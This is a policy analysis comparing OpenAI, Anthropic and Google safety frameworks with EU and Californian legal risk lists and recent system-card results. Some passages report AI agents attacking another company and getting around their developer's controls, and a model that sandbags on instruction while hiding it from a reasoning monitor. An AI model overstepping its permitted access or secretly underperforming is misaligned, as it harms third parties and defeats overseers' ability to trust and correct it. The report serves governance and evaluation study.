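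The weakness of this approach is that a risk that belongs to every category may have no threshold and no published results in any of them. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework already has this problem. OpenAI commits to publishing test results only for Tracked Categories, and the commentary points out that this leaves out long-range autonomy, which may be the crucial ability for deciding when to apply misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could keep its new monitoring rules for all capable models and also make Undermining Safeguards a Tracked Category. It would then have to set a threshold for this behaviour and publish its test results with each major release. The incident gives OpenAI far more evidence for setting that threshold than it had in 2025, although a threshold based on these agents might not detect a model that deceives people more carefully.

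## The separate lists written for regulators

A developer may have two lists of risks, one it chose for itself and one shaped by law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has no Tracked Category for loss of control. But the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators in California and the European Union, has had a loss-of-control category with three levels since May 2026. Anthropic has a similar document, which covers cyber attack and nuclear weapons even though the company's voluntary policy has no threshold for either.

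### The European and Californian lists

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", in Europe. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to fulfil those duties, which apply whether or not a company uses the Code. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page.

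According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a closed definition instead. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the law, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

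- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These limits are far lower than the companies' own. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so California's financial limit is at least a hundred times lower. A model that gave someone expert-level help to kill 60 people with a chemical weapon could pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition but would probably stay below Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

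In other ways, California's definition is narrow. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to shut down hospitals and causes $2 billion in damage, with a gang member directing each step. The model acted under human oversight and didn't escape anyone's control, so the attack appears to fall outside the definition. In Europe, it would clearly count as cyber offence. The single-incident rule also excludes a hundred separate attacks that cost $50 million each, even though they total $5 billion.

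California's list does not include harmful manipulation. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law targets catastrophes rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation or loss of privacy.

California's definition also sets a baseline, by excluding risks from information that people could already find in a substantially similar form outside a foundation model. This baseline has no fixed year, so it is closest to Google's comparison with a world without generative AI. As people publish more information, a model's help may stop counting under the definition even if the model hasn't changed.

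The Californian law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The voluntary frameworks don't depend on computing power in this way, so a small model specialised in biology could reach OpenAI's High threshold and still be outside the law.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as both the framework California requires and the public summary the European Code calls for. In its 28 May announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

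The four categories are the same as the Code's, but OpenAI also includes elements of California's definition. For example, its loss-of-control category covers crimes that a model commits unsupervised, which are on California's list. OpenAI's figure is "50 fatalities", whereas California also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would exceed California's limit but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI presents the figure as an example of systemic risk, so it may not intend to exclude such an attack.

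OpenAI calls its levels "tiers", and most of them come from the Preparedness Framework:

| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help similar to public resources, or technical help with known methods | Close to the High threshold | Nearly identical to the Critical threshold |
| CBRN | Little or no advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | The High threshold for known biological and chemical threats | The Critical threshold |
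| Loss of control | Complex tasks below expert level, with deception only when heavily prompted | Expert-level work on long tasks, and reliable evasion of monitoring | Better than the best experts on most projects, with evasion that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

OpenAI's CBRN category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and the category's second tier mentions only those two. A model that helped people make only radiological weapons would belong to the category but wouldn't fit the second tier.

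OpenAI has expanded its coverage of loss of control. A model's tier on OpenAI's scale now depends partly on whether the model evades monitoring of its chain of thought, though OpenAI calls most of the scale exploratory.

The exception is AI self-improvement, which OpenAI places under loss of control in this document even though the tiers fit it poorly. The Preparedness Framework measures self-improvement by how much a model helps researchers or speeds up progress, but none of the loss-of-control tiers mentions the pace of research. The second tier combines expert-level work with an ability to evade detection. A model that greatly accelerated OpenAI's research but couldn't hide anything from its overseers would meet only half of that description, though it might well be rated High under the Preparedness Framework.

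The second framework has a category for harmful manipulation but no levels within it. OpenAI says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may address influence operations better than testing before release. It gave a similar reason in 2025 for leaving persuasion to its other policies. The category obliges OpenAI to discuss the risk but doesn't define how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI did anything differently.

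The document also describes OpenAI's procedures for reporting incidents and updating its reports. OpenAI will decide at least every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. It will also record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, before the Californian law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. In the announcement, Anthropic listed cyber offence, CBRN, and AI sabotage and loss of control as risks, and said it had a tiered system for evaluating models against them.

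By July 2026, when Anthropic updated the summary of its safety commitments, the framework also covered harmful manipulation. Anthropic doesn't explain the addition in the summary. California doesn't require it, so the most likely reason is the European Code. With this fourth category, Anthropic's compliance list closely matches OpenAI's.

This helps to explain the gaps in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic still has levels for assessing cyber attacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, but they are in the compliance framework, which it published two months before rewriting the policy.

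It is less clear whether Anthropic dropped them from the voluntary policy for that reason. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic may also have seen less need to keep every risk in both documents because it had the compliance framework. But it kept known chemical and biological weapons in both, so this can't be the whole explanation.

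Anthropic says its voluntary policy doesn't use legal definitions because the company wants to keep that policy focused, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". Anthropic leaves legal requirements to separate documents.

If Anthropic adopted California's definition, its policy would have to address an incident that caused $1.1 billion in property damage, which falls far short of destabilising global systems. Anthropic could add a second, lower set of thresholds, but that would make the policy longer and less focused. If it used only the legal definition, it would lose the distinction between a serious accident and a threat to civilisation. California's definition also differs from the European one, so no single definition would satisfy both.

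Separate documents also have a legal advantage for Anthropic, though it does not give this as its reason for separating them. California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. By naming a different document for that purpose, Anthropic can make ambitious statements in its voluntary policy, and later withdraw them, with less legal risk.

### Google's framework

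It is unclear whether Google uses its Frontier Safety Framework for both purposes. In the overview and scope of version 3.1, Google presents the framework as an addition to its own responsibility practices and doesn't name a law it is meant to satisfy. Google cites Anthropic's compliance framework only as one of several documents that informed the wider discussion of safety frameworks.

The content of Google's framework would suit a regulator. CSET describes a European procedure in which companies identify risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards until they are. Google organises its process in much the same way, under headings such as "Risk Identification" and "Risk Acceptance Determination". Its four categories also closely match the European list, since misalignment overlaps with loss of control. Google may have written the framework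 with the Code in mind, but the two could also be similar because the Code and the companies' frameworks influenced each other.

If Google uses this framework to comply with California's law, its statements about critical capability levels (CCLs) are more than voluntary promises. If it has a separate document for regulators, the two documents may have different categories or thresholds, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do.

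### How the legal and voluntary lists correspond

The table compares the legal lists with the developers' own. "None" means the document has no category or threshold for the risk. Google has only one column because, of its documents, only the Frontier Safety Framework has categories that can be compared here.

| Risk | Law | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, compliance | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance | Google |
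|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | EU and California | Tracked Category | CBRN | CB-1 and CB-2 | CBRN | CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | EU and California | Research Category | CBRN, but absent from Tier 2 | None | CBRN | CBRN |
| Cyber attack | EU; California if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Tracked Category | Cyber offence | None | Cyber offence | Cyber |
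| Harmful manipulation | EU only | None | Harmful manipulation, without tiers | None | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Loss of control | EU and California | Research Categories | Loss of control | Misaligned systems threshold | AI sabotage and loss of control | Misalignment, combined with ML R&D |
| Automated AI research | **No direct counterpart** | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control | Automated R&D threshold | Not a named category | ML R&D, combined with misalignment |

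The clearest mismatch is automated AI research, which has thresholds in all three companies' voluntary frameworks but appears on neither legal list. The laws can still cover it indirectly if it leads to a listed harm, for example if faster research produces a model that escapes control. The European duty to look for further systemic risks could also apply. But under Californian law, a sudden doubling in the speed of a company's AI research is not in itself an incident.

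In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would require developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency that could act on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four categories as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. Anthropic therefore wants a legal category for automated research, although it hasn't named one in its own compliance framework.

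### Is the law producing a common list?

Anthropic and OpenAI have very different voluntary lists, but their frameworks for regulators now name the same four areas. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example framework for developers that draws on a draft of the European Code, is also arranged under these four headings.

Common headings are useful even without common thresholds, because readers can expect both companies to address nuclear weapons and manipulation, and a company that dropped a category would have to explain why to a regulator. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, no such list required it to keep the category.

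But the agreement doesn't cover what a model must be able to do to reach a threshold. California requires each large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but lets the developer choose them. When the developer releases a model, it must summarise the assessments it made under its own framework. Two companies could therefore both comply with the law when reporting on "cyber offence", even if they tested for quite different abilities.

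In its findings, the California legislature said that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough and called for reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The law makes reporting mandatory, but developers still set most of the standard.

Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act, so the lists are also not fully independent of the companies. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* complains that companies are writing the standards against which they are graded, and considers those standards largely inadequate. If lawmakers took their categories from the companies, and the companies then copied them back into compliance documents, the agreement between the lists is weak evidence that these are the right categories.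 Lawmakers didn't copy everything, since they left out automated research, but the companies' own lists are more complete in that respect.

### Which document binds more

The compliance frameworks have more legal force, but they may contain weaker promises. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest developer with these duties, so damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

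The law also affects the voluntary policies, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. A company that claimed in its voluntary policy to have safeguards it had never built could break this rule. A company that honestly stated a plan and later abandoned it probably wouldn't, especially since the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

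Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, makes the strongest version of the criticism. In a post discussed by the blogger Zvi, he called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative to its voluntary policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length and, by Zvi's account, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

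Flexibility is a fair reason not to lock technical details into a document with legal force, because tests and safeguards go out of date quickly. It is a weaker reason to have no firm rule about internal use, because a company could promise to assess every model before its staff use it widely without specifying how.

California does address internal use, but mainly through disclosure. A developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn about a dangerous internal model without the public finding out.

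OpenAI's compliance framework is worded more narrowly than the law on internal use. It applies OpenAI's process to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks from models evading oversight. This wording doesn't clearly include the risk of an employee misusing an unrestricted internal model to design a weapon. The Preparedness Framework is firmer. It requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of models that reach its High cyber threshold, and it halts development at Critical. The compliance framework repeats the cyber thresholds almost word for word but attaches neither rule to them.

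This difference matters if OpenAI breaks its own rules. The Midas Project argues that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026 as the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber, should have triggered the misalignment safeguards. It cites the case as an example of a company evading its commitments. Whether or not the complaint is right, the requirement is in the Preparedness Framework, so if a similar dispute arose today, it would be hard to show that OpenAI had failed to comply with the document it wrote for California.

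Anthropic's voluntary policy also gives outsiders more information about internal use. Its Risk Reports cover internal models that the company thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund consider this a meaningful step forward but note that Anthropic still decides what to redact. They say the reports' contents seem broadly consistent with what California and the European Code expect companies to submit. The main difference is that the public can read the Risk Reports.

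European rules may reach further into development, but how far is uncertain. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that evaluations should cover the "entire model lifecycle", including the time before release. But the drafters describe the duties as applying to providers of models on the EU market, so they might not cover a research model that a company never intends to release.

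The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved such a model. OpenAI's agents attacked another company without human direction and got around OpenAI's controls, so their behaviour fits two of the three kinds on California's list. But the known harm was far below the legal thresholds. The incident could still count as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days, if the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception may not apply. However, the agents mostly exploited technical flaws, and it is debatable whether that amounts to deception.

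## Three developer reports read category by category

The three developers' latest full reports on individual models are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September; Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October; and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November.

Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 is broadly available and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Most of the Anthropic results below come from Anthropic's card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi.

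### What each company found

The column headings give the framework version in force when each report came out.

| Risk | OpenAI, Astra (version 2) | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 (version 3.4) | Google, Argon (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | "Biological and Chemical": treated as High, below Critical | CB-2: not reached | "CBRN": assessed against the CCL and TCL |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No verdict | No threshold in the policy | Part of "CBRN" |
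| Cyber attack | "Cybersecurity": Critical reached | Tier 2: not reached | "Cybersecurity": assessed against the CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | No verdict | No threshold in the policy | "Harmful Manipulation": assessed against the CCL |
| Automated AI research | "AI Self-Improvement": below High | Not reached, but uncertain | Part of "Loss of Control": no significant end-to-end acceleration |
| Misalignment | No verdict, but results on alignment and monitoring | Risk in high-stakes settings: low | "Loss of Control": assessed against CCLs and a TCL |

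In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google summarizes its frontier assessment by saying it cannot rule out various thresholds. The table does not apply this general conclusion to particular risks.

Anthropic gives a cyber verdict even though version 3.4 of its policy has no cyber threshold. The tier in that verdict probably belongs to its compliance framework. According to thezvi, a Tier 2 model could run complete cyber operations on its own, develop new means of attack, and adapt to keep its access. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires less in one respect, because a model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, even if it can't run a whole operation. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's Critical threshold but fall below Anthropic's Tier 2.

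Google puts automated research and misalignment under "Loss of Control", but its framework calls the same domain "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the previous November, treated machine learning research as a separate domain and took an exploratory approach to misalignment. Anyone comparing the two reports by their headings could easily miss that they cover much of the same material.

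Google also gives its longest assessment, at 15 pages, to harmful manipulation, compared with 12 pages for CBRN and seven for cybersecurity. But the chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections only for cybersecurity and CBRN.

The three companies reached similar verdicts on automated research, but they measured different things. OpenAI gave Astra research tasks, such as finding 41 real bugs that had taken its own researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. This result shows which tasks Astra still fails, but not whether research at OpenAI has sped up. Anthropic estimated how much faster its models are improving. Google found that AI has automated some parts of its research but people remain involved.

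### The forms of verdict

The companies use at least six kinds of verdict. All of them come from the three latest reports except Google's alert threshold, which comes from ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of the card for an earlier Google model.

| Verdict | Example | What the company claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | Astra, cyber, Critical | The model has the ability | How far beyond the threshold it is |
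| Not reached | Mythos 5.2, CB-2 | The model probably lacks the ability | How close it is |
| Treated as reached | Astra, biology and chemistry, High | The company will apply the safeguards | Whether the model has the ability |
| Cannot be ruled out | Argon, various thresholds | The evidence does not exclude the ability | Whether the model has it |
| Alert threshold reached | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | The model is close enough to prepare for the CCL | How soon a model will reach the CCL |
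| Low risk | Mythos 5.2, misalignment | Serious harm is unlikely | How capable the model is |

"Not reached", "cannot be ruled out" and "treated as reached" are not points on one scale. "Cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence. It could apply to a weak model that a company has barely tested, and better tests could change it to "not reached" without any change in the model. "Treated as reached" describes what the company will do, and a cautious company may say it about a model that a less cautious one would call "not reached".

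Anthropic reached an uncertain verdict on its own acceleration, but the same results could have supported other verdicts. Under the standard Google applies to stealth, Anthropic would have had to say that it could not rule out a doubling, since about a third of its fits of the trend showed one. If it had followed OpenAI's approach to biology, it might have treated the threshold as reached.

Two of these forms can also occur together. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and therefore applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

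A company can also move from one form to another as its models change. In July 2026, Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said that Google had not yet reached a critical capability level. She added in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that Google would not launch a model that reached one without appropriate mitigations. Three months later, Google could not rule out several thresholds for Argon. This is less reassuring than King's statement but doesn't contradict it, because Argon may not have reached those thresholds.

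A developer can report a threshold as "not reached" while growing less sure of that judgment. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 in June, two weeks after rewording CB-2. It judged that the model was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This finding would have been harder to reconcile with "not reached" under the previous wording, which asked about significant help, though the old standard of harm was also higher.

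### Chemical and biological weapons in full

OpenAI bases its verdict mainly on automated tests with numerical thresholds, while Anthropic relies more on people who try to do difficult work with the model.

#### OpenAI's tests for High

OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing. It therefore used four tests of troubleshooting and practical knowledge. In most of them, the model has to work out why an experiment went wrong from a written description.

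Astra's training makes it refuse some of the questions, so OpenAI publishes two scores for each test, one that counts refusals as wrong and a cautious one that counts them as right. The gap between the two is the share of questions refused, which readers can use to calculate a score that excludes refusals.

| Test | Human comparison | Threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
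|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Most common expert answers | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

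Except in the tacit knowledge test, the threshold is roughly the score that an expert would need to beat 80% of the other experts.

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds on the cautious score, so OpenAI treats it as High. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra refused about 16 of the 60 questions, and it falls below the threshold only if those refusals count as wrong answers.

OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may now be too easy to show differences between models, and is considering retiring both. That would leave one test above its threshold and one below. OpenAI also says further laboratory studies of how much the model helps people could change its conclusion. "Treated as High" is therefore the appropriate wording for the verdict. Astra outperforms most experts on questions about some laboratory problems, but these tests do not show that a novice with Astra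 could carry out the work.

#### OpenAI's tests for Critical

For the Critical level, OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict the results of biological experiments, as an indication of whether it could help an expert design something new. Because the ordinary model refuses much work in this area, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. Where OpenAI reports both results, the table gives the better one.

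| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid | How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| SHP2 | How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 | How well proteins from bat coronaviruses let a virus enter different mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid | Which mutations appear next as bacterial viruses and DNA evolve together | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

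Astra missed all four thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Refusals do not explain the low scores, because the helpful-only version did only slightly better than the ordinary one on the coronavirus and phage tests and slightly worse on SHP2. On the AAV test, Astra scored almost exactly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The last three tests in the table are new, and OpenAI calls their thresholds preliminary. It set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the phage test it also used a statistical baseline. No people took these tests for comparison. OpenAI acknowledges that the experiments are only indirectly related to weapons. The phage test, for example, involves viruses that infect bacteria, not humans.

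The four tests also cover only one route to Critical. A model can qualify another way, by completing all the work on a biological threat without human help, and predicting experimental results is only a small part of that work. A model could probably do badly on all four tests and still be good at running automated laboratory equipment.

OpenAI was retiring two older tests and explains why. In one, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, and Astra scored zero. If naming just that protein earns credit, picking one at random would succeed about 20% of the time, so Astra's score can hardly be a straightforward measure of biological skill. Some early versions of the model also learned the number of correct answers from the name of a setting on the test computer. In the other test, a computer program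 judged DNA designs, and OpenAI worried that a strong model might learn to reproduce the program's mistakes.

All ten tests, including the two retired ones, concern biology, so the card has a chemical verdict but no chemical capability test behind it.

#### SecureBio's results for Astra

Before Astra's release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a pre-release version and a helpful-only version with OpenAI's safety classifiers switched off. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test, but it scored 61.6% on another knowledge test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%.

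Astra's progress was clearer in practical computing tasks. The helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance on average when SecureBio asked it to reproduce biological AI models from papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also produced the first answer to receive full marks on both criteria in a test of evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous DNA. SecureBio's experts questioned how efficient and reliable the method would be, so it may not work in practice.

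These results generally support OpenAI's decision to keep High safeguards. They are weaker evidence on whether Astra is below Critical, because the gains came in long, independent tasks that OpenAI's four prediction tests only partly measure.

#### Anthropic's exercise with expert teams

For CB-2, Anthropic needs to know whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. In the exercise that thezvi quotes, teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders rated the teams' reports. Each scenario had 16 participants, who estimated what they could have done in 16 hours without the model.

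- Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said that the task would have been impossible in that time.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, an earlier model, was 8.4.
- No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model supported literature review and computation well, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and relied on papers that were only superficially relevant.

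Assuming an eight-hour working day, 16 hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model sped up the work by a factor of about 7.5. This effect is large, but it is based on people's opinions about what they could have done without the model, rather than on a comparison with a group that tried the same task without it. Participants may exaggerate the help they received, and graders may misjudge how long an expert would need.

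The low feasibility scores are the strongest evidence for Anthropic's verdict, because producing a plan more than seven times as fast does not make it practical. The reported errors of judgement also support the verdict, since a leading specialist is valuable largely for knowing which ideas are worth pursuing. The teams also reported operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model, so better software could raise the scores without a better model.

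thezvi agrees with the verdict but asks what higher score would have changed it. OpenAI's preliminary thresholds at least tell readers what result would count as a warning. Anthropic's exercise is closer to the actual threat, but a reader can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would be enough to reach CB-2.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, raises a similar concern. The reviewers found that most of Anthropic's case depended on labour-intensive exercises in which models failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. As far as they knew, Anthropic last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, when it added an RNA design task. Exercises with experts are slow and expensive, which is a growing problem for a company that releases several models in a few months.

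#### Google's assessment

Google assesses Argon against its two CBRN thresholds. It presents threat models, tests for each threshold, additional question-and-answer tests and independent external testing. It also examines whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed in them. Google reaches one conclusion for the whole category.

thezvi found the 217-page report frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant. He also accuses Google of choosing a different earlier model for different comparisons, sometimes Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users, and not weapons. But a changing comparison would be just as misleading in biology, where the improvement over earlier models is part of what readers want to know.

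### Tests that developers share

The virology test in OpenAI's table is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic also used VCT as a test for CB-1 in its June card, with a contribution from the Center for AI Safety. This shared use allows a rare comparison of models in biology, but even the results for Astra alone vary considerably.

OpenAI reports scores of 55.8% and 63.1%, depending on whether refusals count as wrong or right. SecureBio reports 57.8% because it left refusals out and tested a pre-release version of the model. Leaving refusals out of OpenAI's results gives about 60.2%. If another developer reported 60% for its model without explaining how it scored refusals, nobody could tell whether that model was better or worse than Astra.

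The question set can also affect scores. SecureBio has a second version of the test, VCT-v2, on which Astra scored 57.7%, almost the same as on the original. Other models may not do equally well on both.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use several of the same hacking tests. In one of them, ExploitGym, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 341 of 869 challenges, or 39.2%. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%. OpenAI's version also has 869 challenges, so the task set is probably the same.

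Astra appears to lead by about 28 challenges, but differences in procedure could easily produce a gap of that size. OpenAI used an updated version of the test that kept the model offline and prevented it from installing software. OpenAI limited the tokens (pieces of text) a model could produce but set no time limit, and an AI judge rejected attacks that used a different flaw from the intended one. If Anthropic used the older version, set a lower token limit, or accepted any successful attack, the scores would measure somewhat different things.

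The number of attempts could matter even more. A model that succeeds half the time on 75 of the challenges would solve about 38 of them with one attempt each, but about 66 if the best of three attempts counted. That difference of 28 is as large as Astra's apparent lead. Astra's percentage may be an average over several runs, because no whole number of challenges out of 869 rounds to 42.4% (368 would be 42.3% and 369 would be 42.5%).

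The security company Irregular ran Astra on CyScenarioBench, another shared test, which consists of long hacking tasks. Astra solved nine out of ten tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. One company could therefore accurately report 90% and another 59% for the same performance. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 also made substantial progress on this test, but comparing it with Astra would be meaningful only if both figures were averages or both counted tasks solved at least once.

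A third test, ExploitBench, no longer separates the two models. Astra scored 100%, and thezvi considers the test essentially saturated for Anthropic as well. OpenAI allowed five attempts on each of 41 flaws and gave full credit if any attempt took complete control of the target program, so a model that succeeded only once on each flaw would also score 100%.

Astra may also have remembered some of the answers. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another from 2024, and used that instead. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, so memory can't explain all of its advantage.

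### What the reports leave out

OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of its card as a public summary of an internal report. It also withholds the names of the products that Astra broke into and its three detailed biological attack scenarios, which it showed only to selected outsiders. These omissions are reasonable because the details could help attackers, but they limit what readers can verify.

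The missing names matter most for OpenAI's cyber verdict. OpenAI asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

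Irregular's independent tests only partly support this. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI specifically mentions hardened systems in its threshold for Critical. The two sets of results may be compatible, since Irregular may have defined "fully hardened" more strictly and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 assistants at once. The finding that moves Astra from High to Critical still rests largely on OpenAI's own experiments.

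### Models that recognise tests

In all three cases, the conclusion that a model is below a threshold depends on the assumption that the model did its best. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning detected less than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

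OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to behave this way. OpenAI has not shown that Astra underperformed in the biological tests. But a 16-point drop would be more than enough to put a model below many thresholds, so possible underperformance weakens any "not reached" verdict.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also raised concerns, concluding that two of Astra's abilities could help a model avoid monitoring. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also follow instructions about what to include in its written reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48%. AISI had too little time to test whether Astra could actually avoid monitoring, and it made no overall claim about how easy the model is to monitor.

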